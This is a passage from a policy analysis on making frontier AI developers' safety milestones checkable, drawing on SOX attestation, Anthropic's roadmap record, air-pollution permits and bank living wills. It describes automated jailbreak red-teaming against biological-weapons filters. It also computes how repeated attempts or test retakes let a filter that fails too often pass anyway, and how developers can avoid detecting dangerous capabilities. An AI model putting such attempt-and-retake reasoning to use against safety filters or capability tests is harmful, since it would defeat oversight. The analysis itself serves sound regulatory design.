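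The main objection to attestation is its cost. The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60 percent of those that now need it. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites the agency's 2019 estimate of $210,000 a year per company and a 2017 study that put the increase in audit fees at about $100,000. The newly exempt companies would be larger on average, so they could save more.

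The analysis also describes the best evidence that some companies can do without attestation. In 2020 the SEC exempted a group of companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Many of them stopped obtaining attestation, yet a later study found no significant difference between them and companies still covered in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or the quality of the accounts. However, those companies had been through years of controls audits and may have kept their good habits for a while. The SEC expects any deterioration after its new exemption to be gradual.

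*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, found a similar result. The likelihood of material misstatements fell more at companies that had just begun to publish management's assessment than at slightly larger ones already subject to auditor attestation. But companies that start with worse controls have more room to improve, so this does not show that managers' reports are as good as auditors' opinions.

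Another objection is that audits change the controls. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that an unintended effect of section 404 was to lead companies to design controls that are easy to audit. This is a serious risk for AI safety. An auditor can easily check a log showing that two people approved each request for access to the weights, but it is much harder to establish whether they read the requests. A company that expects only the log to be checked will put its effort into the log rather than into reviewing requests.

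The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies voluntarily obtained auditor attestation in 2024, which suggests that most thought it was not worth the money. But the SEC cautions that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. Nearly all the benefit of a frontier developer's safety check goes to outsiders, so developers are likely to obtain too few checks voluntarily. Dropping attestation may also save less money than the fees suggest. RSM, an audit firm with an interest in the answer, told the SEC that auditors would still have to test many of the controls to audit the accounts.

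The case for exemption is strongest where another outside check remains. Every exempt company in these studies still had an auditor examine its accounts, and the larger companies that the SEC wants to exempt are also watched by analysts and big investors. A developer's safety filing may have no other outside check. The research supports making the outside check cheaper but gives little support for removing it entirely.

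Borrowing Kinney and Shepardson's method of working back from known mistakes could reduce the outside checking needed. After a safety incident or missed milestone, a developer would have to state which control should have prevented it and whether anyone had known the control was weak. An outside reviewer could then concentrate on the few controls whose failure would do the most harm before anyone noticed, such as those protecting the model weights, and leave the rest to management's assessment.

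## How voluntary dated commitments have fared

AI developers have been making dated safety promises since at least 2023, with no law to enforce them. They have mostly kept promises to publish a document, though sometimes late. Their record is worse on promises that would take computing power or staff away from other work. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which has published a list of goals with target dates since February 2026 and logs changes to the list. By late October it had closed seven goals, counting six as met and retiring the other after its deadline had passed.

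### Three earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, over the same period. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near its 20 percent.

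The four-year goal is not due until July 2027, but the team assigned to it lasted less than a year. OpenAI put a number on the computing power it promised the team, but outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise, because it gave no yearly schedule and published no accounts of what the team used. If the team got 2 percent in its first year, the company could say the rest would come later. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist.

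Companies did better on the next promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. About ten did so in time, counting a draft from xAI, and several of those published in the last two weeks. Mistral AI and Samsung were among the companies that had published nothing. The deadline probably helped, since it fell on a public occasion and anyone could see who had missed it. But publishing a framework takes few resources compared with giving up a fifth of a company's computing power.

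xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. That date, 10 May 2025, passed in silence until the Midas Project, a watchdog group, drew attention to it. xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. It paid no penalty beyond some bad press.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

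Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a better test of dated commitments because it covers several kinds of work and Anthropic keeps the old versions. The archive gives each closed goal's original wording, its target date and usually how confident the company was of meeting it. The table lists every goal that Anthropic has given a date.

| Goal | Original target | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
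| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Announced as done on 2 April | Met |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal | Met, not renewed |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | New date of 30 September; "broadly achieved" | Moved, then mostly met |
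| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Framework dated June | Met |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built | Met |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October | Redefined, then dropped |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October | Met early |
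| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open | Pending |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open | Pending |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Pending |
| Publish a proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open | Pending |
| Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open | Pending |

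Meeting six of the seven closed goals is a good result, but Anthropic set the goals and judged whether it had met them. Several required only a document or a decision to start something. Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting the two goals due on 1 April, but these were to choose a project and write a report, which a company of its size was unlikely to fail to do.

### The red-teaming goal

The most demanding goal that Anthropic has met was to make its in-house *red-teaming* (attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses) match the combined efforts of paid outsiders at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

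Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with human entrants in contests it had run against its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Each contest question asked for something the filters should block. Anthropic gave the system the same eight questions and three generations of the filters, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the contests had taken weeks or months.

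This is by far the most informative result in the log because the system and the outsiders attacked the same filters with the same questions, and the outcome is a count rather than a qualitative description. Anthropic also finished almost three months early.

The test was still somewhat easier than the goal. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. The goal also referred to the outsiders' *collective* abilities, while the 24 comparisons used only the best single entry on each question. If 12 people found 12 different ways past a filter, and the system found one that worked better than any of them, the system would win the comparison, but the company might still not know about the other 12. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial in aggregate, and says it will publish more detail.

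Meeting the goal also doesn't show that the filters are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological-weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The dated goal was about how well the company could attack its own filters, while keeping them running was an ordinary duty with no milestone.

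### Goals that moved or lapsed

One of the two security projects Anthropic started in April was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary parts with a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. The company said it wanted the staff to work on its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

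Anthropic handled the change of date respectably, announcing it in advance and giving a reason that others could dispute. That reason is hard to test, however, because the work the staff moved to is not due until July 2027. The company was also careless with the new date. A page it published in May (Anthropic, 2026) gave 15 September in one place and 30 September in another, and the company did not correct the mistake until 29 July.

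On 19 October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had made the inventory and built trial environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, but had done little on physical security. In a single sentence, it described the other project, the prototype that checks which weights produced an output, as both "broadly achieved" and achieved "in full", whereas an executive certifying the result would have had to choose one description.

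The data-retention goal lapsed in a different way. Anthropic has agreed with many of its customers not to keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. In its summary of the goal, the company said that it would analyse the problem and set new goals based on the analysis, but the details required it only to publish a new goal or announce that it would not do so, within six weeks of the report. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish a new goal. It had begun a major project to improve data retention for some future models, and thought that its internal processes would keep the project moving without a public date.

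Anthropic kept its commitment, because the terms allowed for either answer. But the project matters more than the report that led to it, and only the report had a public deadline.

The alignment goal fared worst. Anthropic wanted to have systematic checks by 1 October that its training and the resulting models were consistent with Claude's constitution, a public document describing how it wants the model to behave. One part of the goal was a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of an internal change. In July Anthropic changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. It called the change a clarification, but the 90 days now start later, since training can go on for months before the model is in use.

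The deadline passed without an entry in the log. On 19 October, 18 days later, the company retired the goal.

| What the goal included | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done, and will continue |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | Done at first, then no longer routine |
| Use interpretability (methods for examining a model's inner workings) in its assessments | Done, with evidence in all recent model reports |
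| "Thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the model is aligned | Done less extensively than intended |

Anthropic stopped the routine check of training data because it had found nothing that other reviews missed. That may be a good reason if the check was redundant, but the check may instead have been too weak to detect problems, and the company did not publish enough to tell which. The shortfall in red-teaming is clearer, because the goal was thorough work and Anthropic acknowledges that it did less than it planned.

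Anthropic says it is reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment and will publish more on this. It has set no replacement goal apart from the promise to keep the constitution current. The same page still lists systematic alignment audits among what it expects to have done by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

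In the log, Anthropic describes its goals as completed, moved, clarified or retired, but never as missed. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires its Risk Reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". These reports appear every three to six months, and the last one before the October changes came out on 14 August, so the company should have to account for the alignment goal by mid-February 2027.

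### Deadlines still to come

Anthropic's next deadline is 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal should cover who pays the evaluators, what access they need and what protects their independence. Anthropic still listed the goal as open in late November and had apparently not published the proposal by early December. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which gives it some experience to draw on.

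Anyone will be able to see on 16 December whether the proposal exists, but its quality will be a matter of opinion, as it was with the policy goal due in July. For that goal, Anthropic promised ambitious proposals to manage the industry's risks globally. The framework that Anthropic (2026) counts as fulfilling it is "written primarily with the US federal government in mind", and the company notes that not all of its recommendations would carry over exactly to other countries.

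Anthropic has set two harder goals for 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates attacks with minimal or no human involvement, at first only for possible cyberattacks and on some of the company's products. The other is "moving toward" a state in which the company keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models. Because the goal is only to move toward that state, almost any progress would meet it. The goal for the security improvements due in July is also vague, because the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of them, and six out of ten might or might not count.

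### Why the goals do not bind the company

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied a much firmer commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that commitment in the same rewrite that created the Roadmap.

Anthropic's reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards and the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Those recommendations now include a security standard designed to stop even state-backed thieves from taking model weights.

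This is a serious argument against promising to pause. It is a much weaker explanation of why the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", because Anthropic says it expects to achieve its own plans whatever its competitors do. Another month spent red-teaming Anthropic's alignment arguments would not have let a rival take the lead.

There are better reasons for leaving the goals loose. Research is unpredictable, and a company that had to pay a fine for every missed goal would set easier ones. Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious so that they act as a "forcing function", a public deadline that gets departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. GovAI explains that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

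Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argues that because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, everything depends on trusting it. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME he took the change as a sign that the company was going into "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes the TIME report.

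The critics can point to earlier changes too. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" testing, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website. In March 2025 it dropped a capability milestone as an unnecessary complication. It had committed to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current one.

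Each change had a plausible reason, and three days is trivial, but the company that had to keep the promises also decided when they had become impractical.

GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they note that the commitment was always conditional, since a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They think honest goals are better than commitments nobody will follow, though they worry that other companies will copy the weakening and leave out the new reports. They also suggest that Anthropic could have made a modest binding commitment, such as a minimum number of staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals.

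The record since February mostly supports GovAI. The Roadmap has given outsiders more to examine than the promise to pause did, but it has also shown how easily a company can retire a goal. Anthropic's argument about competitors would be much weaker under a law that applied to all of them, and the company writes that third parties should probably govern every relevant developer. A national law would still not cover developers abroad.

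### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic removes material from the public version of the Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. It gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of its directors. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, since a complete list of unfinished security improvements would help thieves. But outsiders will not be able to tell in July 2027 whether the company finished a strong majority of the list, or whether the items it did not finish were the important ones.

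Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, but has no such rule for the Roadmap. The policy also provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. This review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic maintained a Roadmap without asking whether the red-teaming system was any good. GovAI complains that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

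METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had trouble reaching that judgement without the access METR had as an outside reviewer.

Even then, the public has to take a good deal on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material. Both pieces of work concern how far AI is speeding up AI research, and the goals on the Roadmap have had no comparable outside check.

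Self-reporting can still reveal bad news. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that he was wrong, because the August report contained "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He adds that this assumes the company is not leaving out the worst.

### Other developers

Anthropic said it hoped other developers would publish their own roadmaps, and GovAI hoped so too, but it is not clear that any has. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge and xAI's three-month deadline were single promises, with no public log of changes. The companies that signed the White House accord have dates for hiring auditors, but the government announced those dates. Dates for new AI abilities are easier to find. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level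 AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid setting dates for their safety work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that misses a deadline in its framework may have broken the law, while a competitor that set no deadline has not. Mowshowitz wonders whether this is why Anthropic calls its targets goals instead of commitments. Anthropic does not say so, but it does handle its SB 53 duties in separate documents. Requiring every large developer to file dates would remove the legal advantage of leaving them out.

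## Writing milestones that can be proved met or missed

A law requiring every large developer to file dates would achieve little if companies could attach the dates to promises nobody can check. Many promises in their published safety frameworks can't be checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

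The low scores are unsurprising, because Stelling and colleagues measured a young industry against much older ones. They graded documents instead of behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the Emirati company G42's framework, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues' findings about wording are harder to dispute, since anyone can read the frameworks. Most companies say they "may consider" pausing development, or will do so "as appropriate". No framework sets a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The researchers conclude that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept commitments this vague.

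Some wording has become vaguer over time. Google DeepMind once defined a warning level for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress from 2020–2024 rates, for example by doubling it. The next version kept the phrase but dropped the example and replaced the years with "historical rates". xAI committed in its draft framework to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but in the final version it says only that it "may notify" them.

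The frameworks are more precise about security than about misuse. Amazon scored highest for describing security measures, at 74 percent, by giving details such as the encryption standards it uses. No company scored above 40 percent for describing safeguards against misuse. Security teams can draw on decades of ordinary cybersecurity work. A regulator could therefore demand precise security milestones immediately, but should expect milestones for misuse to take longer.

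### The parts of a milestone

A usable milestone states what the company will deliver, how someone will test it, what result counts as a pass, what evidence the company will keep, when the milestone falls due, who is responsible, and what happens on a miss. Take an invented developer, Larkfield, which has yearly revenue of $10 billion. Its framework contains this sentence: "We will continue to strengthen our safeguards against biological misuse, and may delay a release where appropriate." Larkfield could keep that promise by making one small improvement a year and never delaying anything. Here is the same commitment as a milestone:

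| Part | Larkfield's milestone |
|---|---|
| Deliverable | A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, running on every product that uses Larkfield's best model |
| Test | An outside laboratory sends 2,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 ordinary biology questions, all unknown to Larkfield, to the version that customers use. Two biologists review each answer. Any retake uses new prompts |
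| Pass mark | The filter blocks at least 1,900 of the harmful prompts and refuses at most 40 of the ordinary questions. A harmful prompt counts as blocked only if both biologists find no useful help in the answer |
| Evidence | All 4,000 answers and the biologists' verdicts, the versions and settings of the model and filter, and the results of every earlier attempt, kept for five years |
| Deadline | 1 December 2027, or before Larkfield releases a model trained with more than twice the computing power of its current best, whichever comes first |
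| Responsible officer | The head of safeguards, by name |
| On a miss | Larkfield tells the regulator within 10 business days, explains why, gives a new date and reports monthly until it passes. Until then it may not release a model above the computing limit |

The milestone is long mostly because it closes off ways of passing without doing the work. If the pass mark covered only harmful prompts, Larkfield could pass by refusing nearly every question about biology. If the laboratory tested a special version of the filter, the result would be weak evidence about the version customers use. The milestone also sets out in advance what happens when the two biologists disagree, because otherwise Larkfield would decide after seeing which answer it needed to pass.

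The number of prompts matters a good deal. Suppose the filter really stops only 92 percent of such requests. By luck, it would still score 95 or more on a test of 100 prompts about 18 percent of the time. If Larkfield could take that test five times and report only its best score, its chance of passing would rise to about 63 percent. With 2,000 prompts the filter would have practically no chance of reaching 1,900. (These figures assume that the prompts are independent of one another. Two thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions would be little better than a test of 50.)

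A filter can pass this test and still be inadequate. If every new attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Larkfield would need another milestone on how quickly it notices and suspends people who keep trying.

### Dates and capability triggers

Larkfield's deadline combines a calendar date with an event. Larkfield could have used the date alone, or a capability trigger such as "before any of our models can guide a novice through making a pathogen". The timeline below shows what could happen under each wording. In January 2027, Larkfield wrongly expects that none of its models will have this ability until 2028.

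| 2027 | What happens | Date only: 1 December | Capability trigger, judged by Larkfield | Whichever comes first: the date or the computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Larkfield finishes a much larger model, which has the ability | Filter not yet due | Larkfield's brief tests miss the ability, so it considers the filter not yet due | Filter due before release |
| July | Larkfield is ready to sell the model | It may release | It may release | It must wait for the filter |
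| October | Outside researchers show what the released model can do | Filter still not due | Larkfield accepts that the filter is due | The model is still in-house |
| December | The filter passes its test | Met on time, after five months of unfiltered use | Met late, though Larkfield can say it acted as soon as it knew | Larkfield releases the model with the filter |

If the milestone is only a date, Larkfield can meet it in full while customers use a dangerous model for five months. The capability trigger targets the right thing, but it gives Larkfield a strong reason not to find the capability. If the new model would add 6 percent to yearly revenue, waiting from July to December would cost about $250 million. A tester who reports in May, perhaps honestly, that the results are inconclusive saves the company that money.

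Developers have a lot of control over such results because they decide how often and how hard to test. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded contained little or nothing on how often the company would test its models. Five gave no sign that the company would try as hard as a real attacker to bring out a model's abilities. Some triggers also depend on competitors. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so Meta's model might never reach it if a rival had already released one just as dangerous.

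A drafter can reduce this control by choosing events that need no judgement, such as a release or training that uses a set amount of computing power. These triggers are crude, and a new training method could produce the dangerous ability below Larkfield's computing limit. The plan could therefore add a capability trigger judged by an outside tester, and treat a model as having the ability unless the tests rule it out.

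Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggests that regulators define each risk level by a list of sample tasks. A model that could do any of them, or something equally serious, would belong to that level. Ayobami would also require a developer to act when a model *may* reach the highest level before the next round of tests, so that the developer has some time to prepare.

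The South Korean company Naver already combines a date with an event, saying it will evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. The drawback of this approach is that the date may arrive long before the danger, forcing a company to build a safeguard it does not yet need. That wastes little if the safeguard is a filter, but for one costing hundreds of millions of dollars, such as a network cut off from the internet, a capability trigger with outside testing may be the better choice.

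### Compliance schedules in air-pollution permits

US air-pollution law has used enforceable milestones for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, a large source of pollution such as a refinery needs an operating permit, and its application must include a compliance plan. The eCFR's *Permit applications*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires only a statement that the plant will keep meeting the rules it already meets. If the plant is breaking a rule, it must also file "an enforceable sequence of actions with milestones" that ends in compliance.

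The milestones cover intermediate steps as well as the final result. For example, an incinerator operator's schedule must give the dates by which the operator will award contracts for pollution-control equipment and start building on site, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How do I comply with the increment of progress* (2013). An inspector can check these steps by reading the signed contracts or visiting the site. A rule reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025) requires schedules longer than a year to include legally enforceable steps. A similar rule for hazardous-waste permits, reproduced by FindLaw, allows no more than a year between steps. If a step takes longer and cannot easily be divided into stages, the permit sets dates for progress reports instead.

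A year is too long for frontier AI, but Larkfield could set a step every three months:

- by 1 March, sign a contract with the outside laboratory;
- by 1 June, run the filter on 5 percent of customer traffic;
- by 1 September, complete a trial of the full test and send the regulator the score;
- by 1 December, pass.

If Larkfield had not hired a laboratory by March, the regulator would know nine months before the final deadline that the plan was behind schedule.

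The plant must send a progress report at least every six months. The eCFR's *Permit content* requires the report to give each milestone's planned date beside the date the plant achieved it. The plant must also explain why it missed or will miss any date, and what it is doing in response. This layout leaves little room for phrases such as "broadly achieved", which Anthropic used about one of its own goals. After "reasonable inquiry", a responsible official certifies that each report is true, accurate and complete.

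Plants must keep their monitoring records for at least five years, including who did each analysis, by what method, and the operating conditions at the time. The requirement to record operating conditions is worth copying for AI developers, because a filter test means little without a record of the filter's settings, just as a smokestack measurement means little if the plant was running at half speed.

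Three other provisions would be useful in an AI rule:

- A schedule does not excuse the violation it is meant to end, so the regulator can still act against the plant.
- A plant that asks to change its permit must obey the existing terms in the meantime.
- A plant cannot defend a violation by arguing that it would have had to halt or reduce its operations to comply. Larkfield, similarly, could not excuse a missing filter by saying that the only alternative was to delay the model.

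The Code of Federal Regulations section *What if I do not meet an increment of progress?* requires an incinerator operator that misses a step to notify the regulator within 10 business days, give its reasons and a plan for catching up, and then report every month until it has caught up. Larkfield's clause on missed milestones copies this.

An air-pollution schedule ends in compliance with an existing standard, often a numerical limit with an official measurement method. Nobody has set an equivalent limit for how often a biological-weapons filter may fail. An AI rule can use the same kind of schedule, but someone still has to decide what standard developers must meet by the end of it.

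### Living wills

Banking regulators faced a problem closer to the one AI poses, because they had to judge plans for events that had not happened. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to file resolution plans, or "living wills", which describe how the bank could go through bankruptcy in a rapid and orderly way if it failed. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, decide whether each plan is credible.

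In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the resolution plans of five of the eight largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Each of the five received a letter listing its plan's deficiencies and the action it had to take by 1 October. *Agencies’ Resolution Plan Feedback* (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, 2016) explains that the other three plans had weaknesses too, and that all eight banks had to file a progress report on lesser "shortcomings" and a section for the public by the same date.

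The regulators had to agree before they could impose sanctions. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible, so neither bank faced the threat of restrictions in October. An AI rule could avoid this by giving the decision to one agency.

Four of the five banks fixed their plans. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, so in December the regulators barred it from setting up banks abroad or buying any non-bank company. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), if the bank's new plan, due on 31 March 2017, was still inadequate, the regulators would have capped the size of part of its business. After two years they could have ordered it to sell assets.

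In April, the Federal Reserve (2017) announced that Wells Fargo had fixed the remaining deficiencies and that the restrictions were lifted. In less than four months, the bank had solved two problems that it had failed to solve in the nearly six months before October. This is only one case, and Wells Fargo may have been close to finishing anyway, but it suggests that a limit on growth can prompt a large company to act. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a ban on releasing larger models until the regulator accepts its plan.

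The process was also slow. The banks filed their plans in July 2015, regulators took more than nine months to judge them, and Wells Fargo did not have an acceptable plan for almost 22 months. Frontier developers release several models in that time. An AI regulator would need a fixed period for its own review, perhaps 30 days, and a rule for what happens if it misses the deadline. For example, an application for an air-pollution permit counts as complete if the authority does not object within 60 days, although the authority can still ask for more information.

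It is less clear whether living wills made banks safer. In May 2026 the regulators found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight banks or of 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The banks may have become better at planning, or only at writing plans that satisfy regulators. Credit Suisse had also filed plans, but when it collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over instead of putting it through resolution.

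Some regulators now have doubts too. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, an FDIC board member, abstained from the vote to release the May letters because he saw problems in the planning process. The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants plans to rely less on long narratives by the banks and more on quick access to the data regulators would need in a failure, according to Sanneh's *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (2026). Later that June, the FDIC proposed reducing big banks' planning requirements.

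Hill's criticism is useful to anyone designing an AI safety plan. A 400-page account of Larkfield's approach to safety would take months to review and might contain nothing a regulator could test. Twenty milestones written like those in the table above would fit in about 15 pages.

### Easy promises, ageing plans and attackers

A company that writes its own milestones, and is penalized for missing them, will promise what it has already done or is sure to do. Anthropic's first roadmap goals were to choose a project and write a report, even though missing them carried no penalty. The obvious remedy is for the regulator to list the subjects that every plan must cover, with a minimum standard for each where one exists. Ayobami points to bank stress tests, in which banks estimate how they would survive an economic crisis. Before 2008, the banks invented their own crises. Under the Dodd-Frank Act,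 the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, but the banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly supply the test and let developers decide how to pass it.

Regulators could find reasonable minimum standards by taking the best commitment any developer has already made on each subject, the method Stelling and colleagues used to reach their figure of 54 percent. A company would struggle to argue that a standard was impossible if a competitor had adopted it voluntarily. But 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five, which may make promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. Developers might also stop volunteering ambitious commitments if each one could become compulsory.

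A regulator also needs the power to reject a plan that covers every subject but only weakly, and this will take some judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes criteria that include how difficult a company's commitments are to meet and whether outsiders can understand them. The paper notes that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively. Bank regulators' standard of a "credible" plan is no more exact, and the banks still had to rewrite their plans.

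The second complaint, that fixed plans become outdated, is stronger for AI than for banking. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. A test that Larkfield writes in January may be useless by December if attackers have switched from written prompts to images.

It helps to write milestones around results. "Block 1,900 of 2,000 harmful prompts" will outlast "install version 3 of our classifier", because engineers can change the method without changing the promise. Larkfield could also set firm milestones for the next 12 months and only outline those for the year after. If it needs to change a firm milestone, it should have to publish its reasons and keep to the old one until the regulator agrees. This rule is needed because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had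 weakened the commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification.

Attackers could learn something from a published plan, though how much depends on the milestone. Publishing Larkfield's pass mark reveals little, because anyone can discover roughly how often a filter fails by trying it. But if a developer published "by 30 June, we will require two approvals for access to the weights at our Ohio data centre", thieves would learn where the weights are and how long they have before access becomes harder.

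The usual solution is a confidential annex. Air-pollution permits let a company send sensitive records to the federal regulator under a claim of confidentiality. The banking regulators posted only the public portions of the plans they received in October 2016, according to Mondaq (2016). Larkfield could state in its public plan that it has a milestone on access to its weights, due in the first half of the year, and later report there whether it met the milestone. The annex would contain the location, the exact date and the test.

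Companies will be tempted to put embarrassing material in the annex along with the dangerous material. The rule could require them to give a reason for each item they withhold, and to state in the public plan at least the subject of every milestone and whether they met it. Outsiders still could not judge whether a secret milestone was demanding, so the regulator would need staff who can make that judgment.

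## Choosing who signs and what they certify

When a milestone falls due, someone has to certify the result. Regulators have already decided who must certify, and in what words, for banks' computer security, Facebook's privacy controls and aircraft safety. Their rules are better evidence of what a regulator can draft than of what works, because few have had their effects measured.

| Precedent | Who is responsible | What they put their name to | Most useful part for an AI rule |
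|---|---|---|---|
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | The company materially complied last year, or it did not and here is the timetable for repair | An honest alternative to certifying |
| Facebook's 2019 privacy order | The chief executive and the compliance officers | The privacy programme complies, and the company knows of no undisclosed material failure | A list of what the signatories may rely on |
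| US aviation safety rules | One "accountable executive" | The company's safety policy | The signatory controls the money and the staff |
| California's privacy risk-assessment filings | A member of the executive team | The company did its assessments and the filing is true, under penalty of perjury | A narrow statement of fact |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Each senior manager, for a stated area | A statement of her responsibilities | A name beside each area before anything goes wrong |

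### Who signs

Larkfield, the invented developer, has a biological-weapons filter due on 1 December 2027. In June, its head of safeguards asks for 12 more engineers. The chief executive assigns them to the team building the next model instead, and in November the filter fails its test. The head of safeguards can explain the failure in detail, but the chief executive was the one who could have prevented it, and he knows only that the safeguards team is running late.

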